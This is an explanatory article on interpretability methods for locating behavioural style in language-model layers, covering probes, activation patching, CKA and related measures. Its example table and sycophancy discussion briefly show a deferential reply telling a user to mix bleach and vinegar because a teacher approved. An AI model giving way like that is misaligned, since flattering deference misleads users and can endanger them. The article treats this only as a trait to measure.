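# Where behavioural style is encoded in the layers of language models

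## What a layer holds and what counts as behavioural style

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one, and the program runs again with that token added to the end. Most current models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers that share the same internal design. Models in common use have between about two dozen and more than a hundred layers.

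The same model can give the same information in very different styles. It can sound formal or chatty, blunt or heavily qualified, and it can keep its answer or give way when a user mentions that a professor disagrees. Developers shape these styles through training and through the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Where style is encoded matters in practice because anyone who wants to monitor or alter it inside the model has to choose a layer. But the question "Where is formality encoded?" can have several correct answers for a single model, depending on what counts as the contents of a layer, which token a researcher looks at, whose formality is at issue, and what "encoded" means.

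### Inside one layer

When a prompt enters the model, a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each token position keeps its own vector through every layer, and each layer changes that vector by adding another vector to it. Researchers call the changing vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a set of parts that all add to one shared stream, and most work on the internals of language models now starts from this view.

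A standard layer adds to the residual stream twice. The first addition comes from attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. At a given position, each head compares the vector there with the vectors at the same position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses the weights to blend information from those positions. The blend passes through one more matrix before being added to the stream. Because the heads' outputs are summed, a researcher can isolate what any one head contributed. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property to search for heads that govern persona.

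The second addition comes from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP (also called a feed-forward network). It takes the vector at one position, with the attention output already added, expands it into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to the original length and adds it to the stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that anything passing between layers or positions must travel through the residual stream, and that only the attention heads move it between positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

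The residual stream after layer 20 contains the token's original vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. "What layer 20 holds" can therefore mean either this running total or only what layer 20 added. Liang and colleagues study the two separately because the total doesn't show which component supplied which part. If a researcher can detect formality in the total at layer 20, layer 4 may have put it there. A later layer can also cancel information already in the stream by adding the opposite vector.

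Liang and colleagues number the residual stream by the layer it has just left, while Izawa and colleagues number it by the layer it is about to enter, so "the residual stream at layer 20" refers to points one layer apart in the two papers. This difference hardly matters for a claim about the middle of a model, but it does matter for a claim about one particular layer.

To compare models of different sizes, researchers often use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 0.5. But layers at the same relative depth don't necessarily do the same job. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find only weak support for the idea that separately trained models converge on the same internal representations. A result at half depth in one model is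 therefore at best a reason to look near half depth in another.

### Why earlier text changes every later token

In these models, attention at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones. Suppose the system prompt says "Answer like a pirate" and the user then asks about tides. In the first layer, the attention heads at each word of the question can already draw on the vector for "pirate", so "tides" gets a different activation (the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and token position) than it would without the instruction. In the second layer, the heads draw on positions that have themselves changed, and the difference continues through the later layers. If the question comes before the instruction, the instruction doesn't affect the question's activations.

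Information can also move between tokens in more than one step. Barez and colleagues describe a well-studied case, in which a model continues a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. A head in one layer adds some information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer uses this information to identify C as the likely continuation. An instruction about tone could in principle travel the same way, from the words of the instruction to an intermediate token and then to the answer.

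Once a model begins its answer, the answer's tokens become part of the context. After the model has written "Arr, matey", the activations at the next position reflect both the system prompt and those words. The choice of token position therefore matters about as much as the choice of layer. Some studies take activations at the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists. Izawa and colleagues average activations over all the response tokens, which mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the styled words it produced.

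Almost any change to the beginning of a prompt, even adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather, will alter the activations of every token after it. We therefore learn very little about formality just from finding that activations differ between a formal and a playful prompt.

### Three kinds of behavioural style

Behavioural style is how a model answers, apart from the factual content. Take the question "Can I mix bleach and vinegar to clean my sink?" The correct answer is no, because the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. A model might put its reply in any of these ways:

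| What varies | One answer | A contrasting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse style | "Do not combine these products. The mixture releases chlorine gas." | "Nope! Keep those two apart, unless you want a sink full of chlorine gas." |
| Caution: hedging | "That will release chlorine gas." | "That could possibly release chlorine gas." |
| Caution: refusal | "No. The mixture releases chlorine gas." | "I can't give advice on mixing cleaning products." |
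| Deference, when the user adds "My chemistry teacher says it's fine" | "It is still dangerous, whoever recommended it." | "Your teacher will know best, so go ahead." |

Discourse style covers register (roughly, the level of formality) and voice (the sort of speaker the text suggests). Caution covers how strongly the model states a claim and whether it answers at all. Deference is the weight the model gives to a source that sounds authoritative.

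The definition fits the first row of the table best. It fits refusal and deference less well, because a refusal withholds the content and a deferential answer can replace a true statement with a false one. For deference, researchers can hold the disputed claim constant and vary only its source, such as a chemistry teacher, a stranger or nobody in particular, so that any change in the answer comes from the framing. Researchers more often study sycophancy, a related trait that Izawa and colleagues describe as excessive agreeableness. The two overlap, but a sycophantic model gives way even to a user with no credentials, whereas deference to authority should increase with the source's credentials.

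Linguistics already has terms for describing caution. In *Hedges, Boosters and Lexical Invisibility*, the applied linguist Ken Hyland studies how academic writers separate opinion from fact and show how certain they are. Hedges weaken a writer's commitment to a claim, and boosters strengthen it. Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, applies Hyland's scheme to chatbot output. The hedges include "might", "perhaps" and "arguably", and the boosters include "clearly", "certainly" and "must". Berry calls this use experimental because the scheme was developed from academic prose and does not describe some chatbot habits well, such as remarks that begin "as an AI language model".

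Hedges and boosters are easy to count but harder to interpret. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, uses a fixed list of 57 hedges that includes "around" and "rather", and it warns that such a count shows only that a marker is present, not what function it serves. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses much shorter lists and ignores a marker if a negation appears in the three tokens before it, so "not clearly" does not count as confidence. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found its booster list less reliable because words like "so", "right" and "well" have many other uses.

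A hedge need not correspond to any doubt. Berry notes that a model may produce a rote hedge that it learned to put in certain places. Verbal uncertainty is how unsure an answer sounds, which is distinct from how unsure the model is. Liang and colleagues define the model's own uncertainty as the spread of its predictions, which a researcher can measure at several points in the computation. Measurements at different points can disagree. When they gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a maths question, its sampled answers agreed with one another and were wrong, while its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

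### Style read, style requested, style produced

Researchers who find "tone" in a model's activations have to establish whether it is the tone of the text the model processed, the tone the user requested, or the tone of the reply. All three can differ, as when a user pastes in a furious letter from a customer and asks for a polite reply, but the model writes one that is stiff and slightly cold.

LatentQA, a method Barez and colleagues describe, illustrates the difference. It trains a second language model to answer questions in plain English about the activations of the first. One of its prompts is a polite request for the model to give its next reply a brief sense of triumphant hubris. The model hasn't started its reply at the request's final full stop, so if the activation there carries any hubris, it can only be the hubris requested. But Barez and colleagues warn that the second model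 may reconstruct the prompt from the activation and infer the answer from its wording. In that case, it has recovered only the text of the instruction, not a plan for how the reply should sound.

Researchers can separate the three styles by varying them independently, using angry letters that call for polite replies and polite letters that call for angry ones. Without such a design, the styles vary together, and a measure of one will look like a measure of the others.

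### Three meanings of "encoded"

A claim that a layer encodes formality may mean that a researcher can read formality from the layer's activations, or that the activations change when the text's formality changes. It may also mean that changing the activations makes the output more or less formal.

The parts of a car relate to its speed in different ways. The speedometer needle shows the speed, but bending it does not slow the car down. Pressing the accelerator changes the speed, though the pedal's position is a poor guide to speed on a hill. Cabin noise rises with speed but also on rough roads, so a change in noise need not mean a change in speed. The answer to "Where is the speed?" therefore depends on which of these relations is meant.

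The usual tool for reading information from a layer is a probe, a simple classifier. The researcher collects activations from one layer and token position, labels each of them (formal or casual, say), trains the probe to predict the label, and tests it on unseen examples. High accuracy shows that the information is available at that point, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the label, such as length if the formal examples happen to be longer. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy reflects its capacity to fit patterns more than any information about formality in the activations.

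An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The simplest probes rely on the assumption that a trait such as formality corresponds to a direction in that space, meaning a fixed pattern of raising some of the numbers and lowering others. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more formal the text should be. Researchers prefer directions to single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Steering relies on the same assumption, with a researcher adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs.

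Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Probes and steering have worked for many traits, but in some well-documented cases a model represents something along a curve or across several interacting parts of the space. Finding a direction that works also does not prove that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal: a known direction can push a model towards or away from refusing, but other structures that also matter may remain undiscovered.

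Researchers use activation patching to test what activations cause. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Reply in a formal tone" and "Reply in a casual tone", and save the activations from the formal run. Then they run the casual prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one and let the model compute the rest as normal. If the reply becomes formal, the saved activation carried something that the model uses to set its tone.

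Patching gives much stronger evidence than a probe, but a patch that changes nothing does not prove the activation irrelevant, because models often hold the same information in several places and may use another copy. A successful patch can also mislead about where a trait arises. The model computes its next-token prediction from the residual stream at the last position after the final layer. Replacing that whole vector therefore makes the prediction match the run it came from, whatever the trait, but does not show which layer made the text formal.

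## Measuring how activations differ between two prompts

Researchers usually look for style inside a model by running the same question twice, once after "Answer formally" and once after "Answer playfully", and comparing the activations layer by layer. Each version of the prompt is called a prompting condition. The activations always differ somewhat, but whether the difference reflects style depends on how well the researchers matched the prompts, which token they read the activations from, and how they reduced thousands of numbers to one score. Common scores can give completely different results for the same change.

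### Matching the prompts

A typical comparison uses a few hundred questions and includes each one in both conditions, so that most of the effect of subject matter cancels out. The activation for a question about tides may be far from the one for a question about tax law, whatever the tone. If the formal condition contained more questions about law, the measured difference would reflect subject matter as well as tone.

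The two instructions should also be about the same length and appear in the same place in the prompt. If one is six tokens longer, every later token shifts by six positions, and that shift can change the activations. Even at equal lengths, the words "formal" and "playful" differ in more than style, so researchers should write several versions of each instruction ("Answer formally", "Use a formal register") and check that activations differ more between styles than between paraphrases of one style. A neutral sentence of the same length provides another baseline, since it shows how much adding any sentence changes the activations.

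The researcher then runs the model on every prompt and saves the residual stream after each layer at a chosen token. For each condition, each layer yields a table with one row for each of the $N$ questions and one column for each of the $D$ numbers in an activation. Row $i$ of the formal table $X$ and row $i$ of the playful table $Y$ correspond to the same question.

### Choosing the token

Most studies measure activations at the last token of the prompt, because the activation there carries information about the whole prompt, as Schulte and Rügamer explain in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026). In a chat model, this token is usually a piece of formatting that opens the model's turn, so it is the same in both conditions. Apart from small effects of position, any difference in its activation must therefore have come from earlier tokens through attention.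 This makes the last token a good place to measure what the model has carried forward from the prompt when it starts to answer. It is less suitable for finding a plan for the whole reply, because a formal answer and a playful one may both begin with "The", and the model can still attend to the instruction later.

Activations at the cue words can differ just because the words do. Suppose one prompt contains "My professor says the answer is 12" and the other "My neighbour says the answer is 12". The activations at "professor" and "neighbour" differ even before the first layer, so a large gap there need not reflect authority. The word "12" is the same in both prompts, so a gap at that position shows that information about the source has reached the claim.

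Averaging activations over the response mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the styled words. A researcher can separate the two by feeding the model the same reply under both instructions, so that any difference in activations comes from the instruction. Feeding the model a formal and a playful reply under one neutral prompt isolates the effect of the words.

The choice of which tokens to measure can change a study's conclusion. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families (Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5) five yes-or-no tasks of 5,000 items each, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a scenario plausible. The instruction came before the item, came after it, or was replaced by four solved examples. At every layer, the researchers trained probes to predict the correct answer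 from the average activation over either the item's tokens or the output tokens.

Probe accuracy at the item's tokens varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points depending on how the model was asked, so measuring only there would suggest that instructions have very little effect inside a model. At the output tokens it varied by up to ±2.2 points. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy peaked around layer 15 for the item and layer 17 for the output. The two positions differed far more in how probe accuracy related to the accuracy of the models' answers. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.15 for the item's tokens and 0.62 for the output tokens.

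Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction. Blocking it for the item's tokens lowered the models' accuracy by 4 points and probe accuracy at those tokens by 0.8. Blocking it for every token after the instruction lowered the models' accuracy by 58 points, while probe accuracy fell by 0.8 at the item's tokens and 3.0 at the output. The 58-point fall took the models from about 66% correct to about 8%, whereas random yes-or-no answers would score near 50%. Most of the fall must therefore come from the models losing the instruction to answer "yes" or "no", a confound that Waldis and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully separate.

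The correlation of 0.62 is probably somewhat inflated too. The activation at an output token starts as the vector for the word the model has just produced, so a probe can partly infer the behaviour from the word itself. Agreement between probe and behaviour at the output tokens was highest in the early layers, where the activation has changed least from that vector.

These results don't show that an instruction leaves activations at the earlier tokens unchanged. Probe accuracy can stay the same even if every activation changes, because a newly trained probe adapts to the change. The probes were trained to predict the correct answer to a question about the item, not the style of a reply, and every output was a single word, which leaves very little room for style. The study gives good reason to analyse input and output positions separately, but it is weak evidence about where an instruction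 to be playful takes effect.

### The average shift

The simplest summary of the change from $X$ to $Y$ is the mean-difference vector, the average activation in one condition minus the average in the other:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - x_i)$$

Its length, $\lVert d \rVert$, measures how far the centre of the activations has moved. Lengths are hard to compare across layers, because activations tend to grow with depth. A shift of length 5 may be large at layer 3 and trivial at layer 30. Researchers therefore often divide by the typical size of an activation, which gives a relative norm:

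$$r = \frac{\lVert d \rVert}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert}$$

Neither number says which way the centre moved. For that, researchers use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It works well for comparing two mean-difference vectors, say one for formality and one for caution, but badly for raw activations that share a large component. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but subtracting the shared 100 from their first coordinates changes it to −1.

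The mean-difference vector keeps only what the questions have in common. If half the questions move one way and half move the opposite way by the same amount, $d$ is zero, although every activation has changed. A style instruction could well act like this, for instance by pulling very technical and very chatty material towards one middle register. To catch such changes, a researcher can add up the squared movement of every row before any averaging takes place:

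$$\frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - x_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

This relative squared change is zero only if the activations are identical for both prompts, but it does not distinguish between kinds of change.

### Comparing the arrangement of the points

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the examples with one another inside each table before comparing the tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) brought the measure into the study of neural networks. If the questions about tides and waves are close together in both $X$ and $Y$, and far from the question about tax law in both, the two tables have a similar structure, even if the points are in different positions in each.

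The calculation begins with centring. From each column the researcher subtracts that column's mean, which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Linear CKA, the most common version, is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^\top \tilde X \rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde Y^\top \tilde Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number results from forming two tables of relations, $\tilde X\tilde X^\top$ and $\tilde Y\tilde Y^\top$, with one entry for every pair of questions, and taking the cosine similarity between them. It runs from 0 to 1.

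Procrustes distance also begins with centring. It then rotates or reflects one cloud of points to lie as nearly as possible on the other, and measures what is left:

$$d_P(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\,\lVert \tilde Y - \tilde X Q \rVert_F$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. A distance of 0 means the two clouds have the same shape and size. Some versions first scale both clouds to the same size, so the distance depends only on shape.

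A hypothetical example with three points in two dimensions shows how these measures can give different results. The activations under the formal prompt are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), one for each of three questions, and the playful prompt changes them in one of four ways.

| Change under the playful prompt | Length of mean difference | Relative squared change | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
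| Add (3, 1) to every point | 3.16 | 3.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Double the second coordinate | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.56 |
| Double the first coordinate | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.56 |
| Turn the points 90° about their centre | 0 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |

Adding (3, 1) moves the centre by √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, the largest shift in the table, and CKA is exactly 1. This holds for any common shift. If $y_i = x_i + v$ for every question, the mean of $Y$ is the mean of $X$ plus $v$. Subtracting the mean gives

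$$y_i - \bar y = (x_i + v) - (\bar x + v) = x_i - \bar x$$

so $\tilde Y = \tilde X$, and the top and bottom of the CKA formula are equal. The size of $v$ makes no difference. A shift a thousand times as long as the activations themselves would still give a CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0.

CKA doesn't detect constant shifts in activations, which is a problem for research on style because the most common way to steer a model's tone is to add one fixed vector to its activations. CKA between the original and steered activations is still exactly 1 at the layer where the researcher adds the vector.

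Doubling the second coordinate changes only the third point, from (0, 2) to (0, 4), so the centre moves by just two thirds. But the triangle becomes longer and thinner, and CKA falls to 0.91. The shift is therefore a much larger change than the doubling when measured by mean difference, even though only the doubling changes CKA.

CKA also ignores the direction of a change. Doubling the first coordinate gives the same score as doubling the second, although the two mean-difference vectors, (0.67, 0) and (0, 0.67), have a cosine similarity of 0. The scores match because rotating $\tilde Y$ leaves the table of relations unchanged. For any rotation $Q$, the new table is $\tilde Y Q Q^\top \tilde Y^\top$, which equals $\tilde Y \tilde Y^\top$ because $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix. CKA therefore gives no information about the directions in which an instruction changes the activations. Two instructions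 with opposite effects on the reply can have identical CKA scores at every layer, so similar scores don't prove that two instructions work in the same way.

The relative squared change is the only measure that detects the quarter turn in the last row, which the mean difference, CKA and Procrustes distance all miss. Later layers would process the turned points differently, because their fixed weights respond to particular directions.

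Whether a shift counts as "common", and so drops out of CKA, depends on what each row represents. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compare system prompts by computing CKA separately for each query, with one row per token, so any shift shared by all the tokens of a query drops out. The example above uses one row per question, so any shift shared by all the questions drops out. The two designs can give different scores for the same model and pair of prompts.

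CKA is also unreliable when the tables have few rows. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that with many features and few rows, ordinary CKA approaches 1 even for random tables. Random points in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost equal distances apart, so two unrelated sets of twenty such points have nearly the same structure. The paper recommends a corrected version, which can range from −1 to 1. Without the correction, a high score on a short query may reflect the query's length more than the effect of the prompt.

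A few large coordinates can also dominate CKA and hide changes in the others. If the three points have third coordinates of 20, −20 and 0 under both prompts, doubling the second coordinate as before gives a CKA above 0.9999 instead of 0.91, because the same change is now small relative to the spread along the third axis. Conversely, a drop in CKA doesn't guarantee that the model is doing anything differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a linear CKA close to zero, because the measure is sensitive to unequal scaling and duplication of features.

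### Finding out what no difference looks like

A researcher can conclude little from a CKA of 0.97 or a relative norm of 0.2 without knowing what the same calculation gives for two prompts that do not differ in style.

For the mean difference, one check is to shuffle the labels. Within each pair, the researcher swaps "formal" and "playful" at random, recomputes $d$, and repeats this many times. If the activation for question $i$ moved by $\Delta_i = y_i - x_i$, the typical length of the shuffled vector is about

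$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2}$$

If the activations for 100 questions each move by 10, chance produces a mean difference of about 1, so an observed mean difference of 9 would show that they moved largely together. In the example where the second coordinate doubles, only one point moves. Swapping labels can flip the sign of $d$ but doesn't change its length of 0.67, so this mean difference is not evidence of a shared shift.

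For CKA, the researcher instead shuffles which row of $Y$ is paired with which row of $X$, so that the row for tides is now paired with the one for tax law. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the shuffled scores to rescale CKA: any score no higher than the top of the shuffled range becomes 0, and perfect similarity stays at 1. This helps show whether the similarity is greater than chance. When $X$ and $Y$ come from the same model, some similarity is expected, because a change of tone should not destroy every relation between tides and tax law. The uncertainty is usually about whether a score is far enough below 1 to matter, which researchers can judge by comparing it with the score for a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase of the same instruction.

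A researcher can also check a mean-difference vector by splitting the questions into two halves, computing a vector from each, and taking the cosine similarity between them. If the similarity is low, the direction reflects the particular questions. For CKA, Usama and Chang report an average of 0.997 from split halves under identical prompts, which gives some idea of how far noise can lower a score below 1.

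Such checks are needed even when a measurement changes smoothly across layers. One example is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of activations locally. Schulte and Rügamer prove that it cannot increase from one layer to the next in networks whose layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Yet earlier studies often found that estimates of it rise in the early layers and fall later, and interpreted this as a sign of abstraction. The standard estimates also rise in Llama-3.1-8B. These curves are repeatable, but they do not track the true intrinsic dimension.

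### What kind of change a prompt makes

CKA, Procrustes distance and the mean difference each leave out part of the change in activations. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) analyse the whole change by finding how complex a map must be to turn the activations under prompt A into those under prompt B. They fit five kinds of map, each of which includes the simpler kinds above it in the table. Within each kind, the same map must apply to all the texts.

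| Map | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + b$ | The same shift for every text |
| Rotation with scaling | $b + c(x-a)Q$ | Turning or reflecting the whole cloud and changing its size |
| Axis scaling | $b + (x-a)QD$ | Stretching each axis of the rotated cloud by its own factor |
| Affine | $b + (x-a)M$ | Mixing all the coordinates in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | $b + g(x-a)$ | Bending the cloud, with a small neural network as $g$ |

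Translation is the mean-difference vector under another name, with $b = d$. Rotation with scaling is the Procrustes fit. For each map, Cheng and Kriegeskorte compute the share of the total squared change that it explains,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error left after the map}}{\text{total squared change from A to B}}$$

and credit each map with what it adds to the one before. In the three-point example, translation explains all of the common shift. When the second coordinate doubles, the total squared change is 4, and moving all three points by two thirds accounts for 4/3 of it, so translation explains one third and the stretch the rest. The researchers fit each map on four fifths of the texts or images and score it on the remaining fifth, in rotation, so a flexible map gains nothing by memorising examples.

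The experiments measured activations at the last prompt token in every layer of three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). The text datasets were 1,920 short stories that varied in topic and emotion, 1,440 passages that varied in topic and writing style, and about 1,250 texts containing numbers. The image datasets covered emotion, artistic style and the number of people in a photograph.

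The writing-style set contains neutral content rewritten in six styles: formal, casual, poetic, technical, journalistic and archaic. The two main prompts are "What topic is this text about?" and "What writing style is this in?", so the model has to name a passage's style but never has to write in it. A chat model may give the answer "archaic" in ordinary modern English. These results therefore concern how a prompt makes the input's style available for an answer, and they do not locate the style of the model's own reply.

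With that restriction, the relative squared change between two open questions, averaged over models and datasets, grew almost steadily with depth, from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. Taking square roots, the change was roughly 1% to 10% of an activation's size early on and 30% to 100% at the end. Some of this growth occurs because the researchers measured activations at the last prompt token. That token is the same under both prompts, so the difference there starts close to zero and has to build up through attention. A study that measured activations at the words of the instruction would find a large difference from the start.

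The content of the prompts also affected how much the activations changed. Replacing an irrelevant question, such as one about the capital of France, with a question about the text produced the largest changes. Going from "Does this text express joy?" to "Does this text express sadness?" produced the smallest.

Translation explained the largest share of the change. It dominated in the early layers and stayed substantial throughout. The affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation with scaling. Axis scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. The more complex maps mostly contributed in the middle and late layers. This order held for all six groups of prompt pairs, but translation explained less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of Llama-3 and Qwen3. Rotation also explained much more of OPT's change on the writing-style passages than on the other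 text datasets. These differences may not be due to OPT's architecture, because it was also the only one of the three models without instruction tuning and received its prompts in a plain question-and-answer layout.

CKA removes translation, which was the largest single component of a prompt's effect in these experiments. A CKA score computed over the same texts would therefore not have reflected that component.

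The small gain from the nonlinear map deserves less weight. Its network passes every activation through 512 hidden units, but an activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the network cannot reproduce every affine map. Cheng and Kriegeskorte treat the figure as a lower bound on what nonlinear maps could explain.

They used a form of activation patching to test which parts of the change affect the output. They gave the model a new text under prompt A, stopped at one layer, replaced the activation at the last prompt token with its mapped version, and let the model continue for up to 50 tokens. For an upper bound, they inserted the real activation from prompt B instead. They used keywords to score whether each reply addressed prompt B's question and answered it correctly. They also checked whether the mapped activations for texts with the same correct answer lay close together and apart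 from the others.

Axis scaling improved the geometry somewhat. The affine map was the first to come near the geometry of prompt B, and the nonlinear map did slightly better. Translation could not have improved the geometric scores, because they depend on distances between activations, and moving every point by the same vector leaves all distances unchanged. Rotation with uniform scaling could not have improved them either, because it keeps those distances in the same proportions. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore leave both maps out of this comparison.

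Translation did change behaviour. In one test on LLaVA-OneVision, prompt A was "What is the capital of France?" and prompt B was "How many people are in this image?" Without intervention, the model answered "Paris". After translation at layer 22, it answered "two", whether the picture contained nobody or a small crowd. Rotation with scaling produced the correct answers of "zero", "four" and "five" for different pictures. Examples like this suggest that the common shift switched the model to counting, while the more flexible maps also supplied the count for the particular image. By analogy, one fixed vector might make a model sound playful in general without fitting the playfulness to the subject, though we can't infer that from a test of counting people.

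The replacement changes the activation at only one layer and one token. The activations at all earlier tokens still come from prompt A, and later layers can use them, so even the real activation from prompt B may not reproduce that prompt's full effect.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether their maps still worked when the wording changed. For Llama-3 on the emotional stories, they fitted maps to three paraphrases of the emotion question and used them to predict the activations under the original wording. These maps did almost as well as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers, where the exact words still mattered. For LLaVA-OneVision on artistic style, maps fitted to paraphrases came close only in the deeper layers. Layers that are this sensitive to wording are poor places to look for style, even if their activations differ greatly between prompts.

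Changing the texts worsened the fit more. Maps fitted to Llama-3's activations for the writing-style passages also worked fairly well on the emotional stories. With maps fitted to the stories and applied to the passages, translation explained a markedly smaller share in the deeper layers. A mean-difference vector from one collection of texts may therefore fit another poorly, possibly in the layers where the prompt has its largest effect.

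## At which layers style can be read from activations

Comparing activations under two prompts only measures how far they move. To test whether a single activation shows that a text is formal or casual, researchers train a probe at each layer and plot its score against depth. The score climbs through the model in some studies, is high from the first layer in one, and falls after the early-middle layers in another. These results differ mostly because the researchers measured different things.

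### Training and scoring a probe

The most common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{formal}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until formal texts get high probabilities and casual texts get low ones. The weights give the direction in activation space that the probe uses.

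A linear probe should be judged only by its score on unseen texts. If an activation has $D$ numbers, the probe can almost always separate $D+1$ training texts perfectly, whatever their labels. With 4,096 numbers, it could get a perfect training score on 4,000 texts labelled by coin toss. All versions of one text should also be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe may recognise the text instead of the style.

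One common score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen formal text a higher probability of being formal than a randomly chosen casual one. Suppose two formal texts get 0.9 and 0.6, and two casual texts get 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four formal–casual pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Another score, balanced accuracy, averages the accuracy on each class, so a probe can't score well by always choosing the more common class.

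A probe's score can rise with depth because of how the probe is trained, even if the information about style is no clearer in later layers. Researchers usually penalise large weights to discourage overfitting. Activations tend to be smaller in early layers, so a probe needs larger weights there and the penalty restricts it more. Rescaling each coordinate to the same spread at every layer avoids this.

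### What a rise or a fall can mean

Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so the activations at all the tokens together can't contain anything about the text that was missing from the input. But a layer can change where the information is and what form it takes, so a curve can rise without the model gaining information about the text.

Style may become readable at a layer because attention has carried the information to the token where the researcher measures, or because the layer has put it into a form that a simple probe can use. For example, suppose that a text is ironic if it describes a disaster in cheerful words or a picnic in grim ones. A linear probe that receives one number for the mood of the words and another for the mood of the subject can't detect the mismatch, because neither number predicts irony on its own. Once an MLP has computed the mismatch and added it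 to the residual stream, the probe can read it directly.

High accuracy from the first layer onward usually indicates a simpler cue than style, such as a telltale word or punctuation mark at the measured token.

If probe accuracy falls in later layers, those layers may have overwritten the information about style or mixed it with other information. Activations near the top of the model have to determine the next token, and the style of the preceding text may matter little for that choice. But earlier layers may already have used the style information, and it may still be available at other tokens or in a form that the probe misses.

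### Four results

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, trained one probe per user to distinguish that user's texts from generic machine-written ones. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, tried to identify which novel a short excerpt came from. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, compared statements that fit a personality trait or belief with statements that don't. Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, studied discourse relations, which are links between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast.

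| Study | Model | Source of the measurement | Score | Result over depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | Last token of a user's text or a machine-written one | AUC of logistic regression | Above 0.85 at every layer, rising with depth |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Last token of an excerpt | Accuracy of a linear probe | Low in early layers, over 90% in deeper ones for longer excerpts |
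| Cintas and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Granite-7B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned (32 layers) | Last token of a statement | Distance between the centres of two groups | Largest in layers 20 to 31 |
| Eichin and colleagues | Aya-23-35B | Attention weights within and between two stretches of text | Accuracy of a small neural network | Levels off around layers 10 to 15, then weakens |

All four studies concern text that the model has processed, not a style requested of it or the tone of its reply.

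### Why the early layers differ

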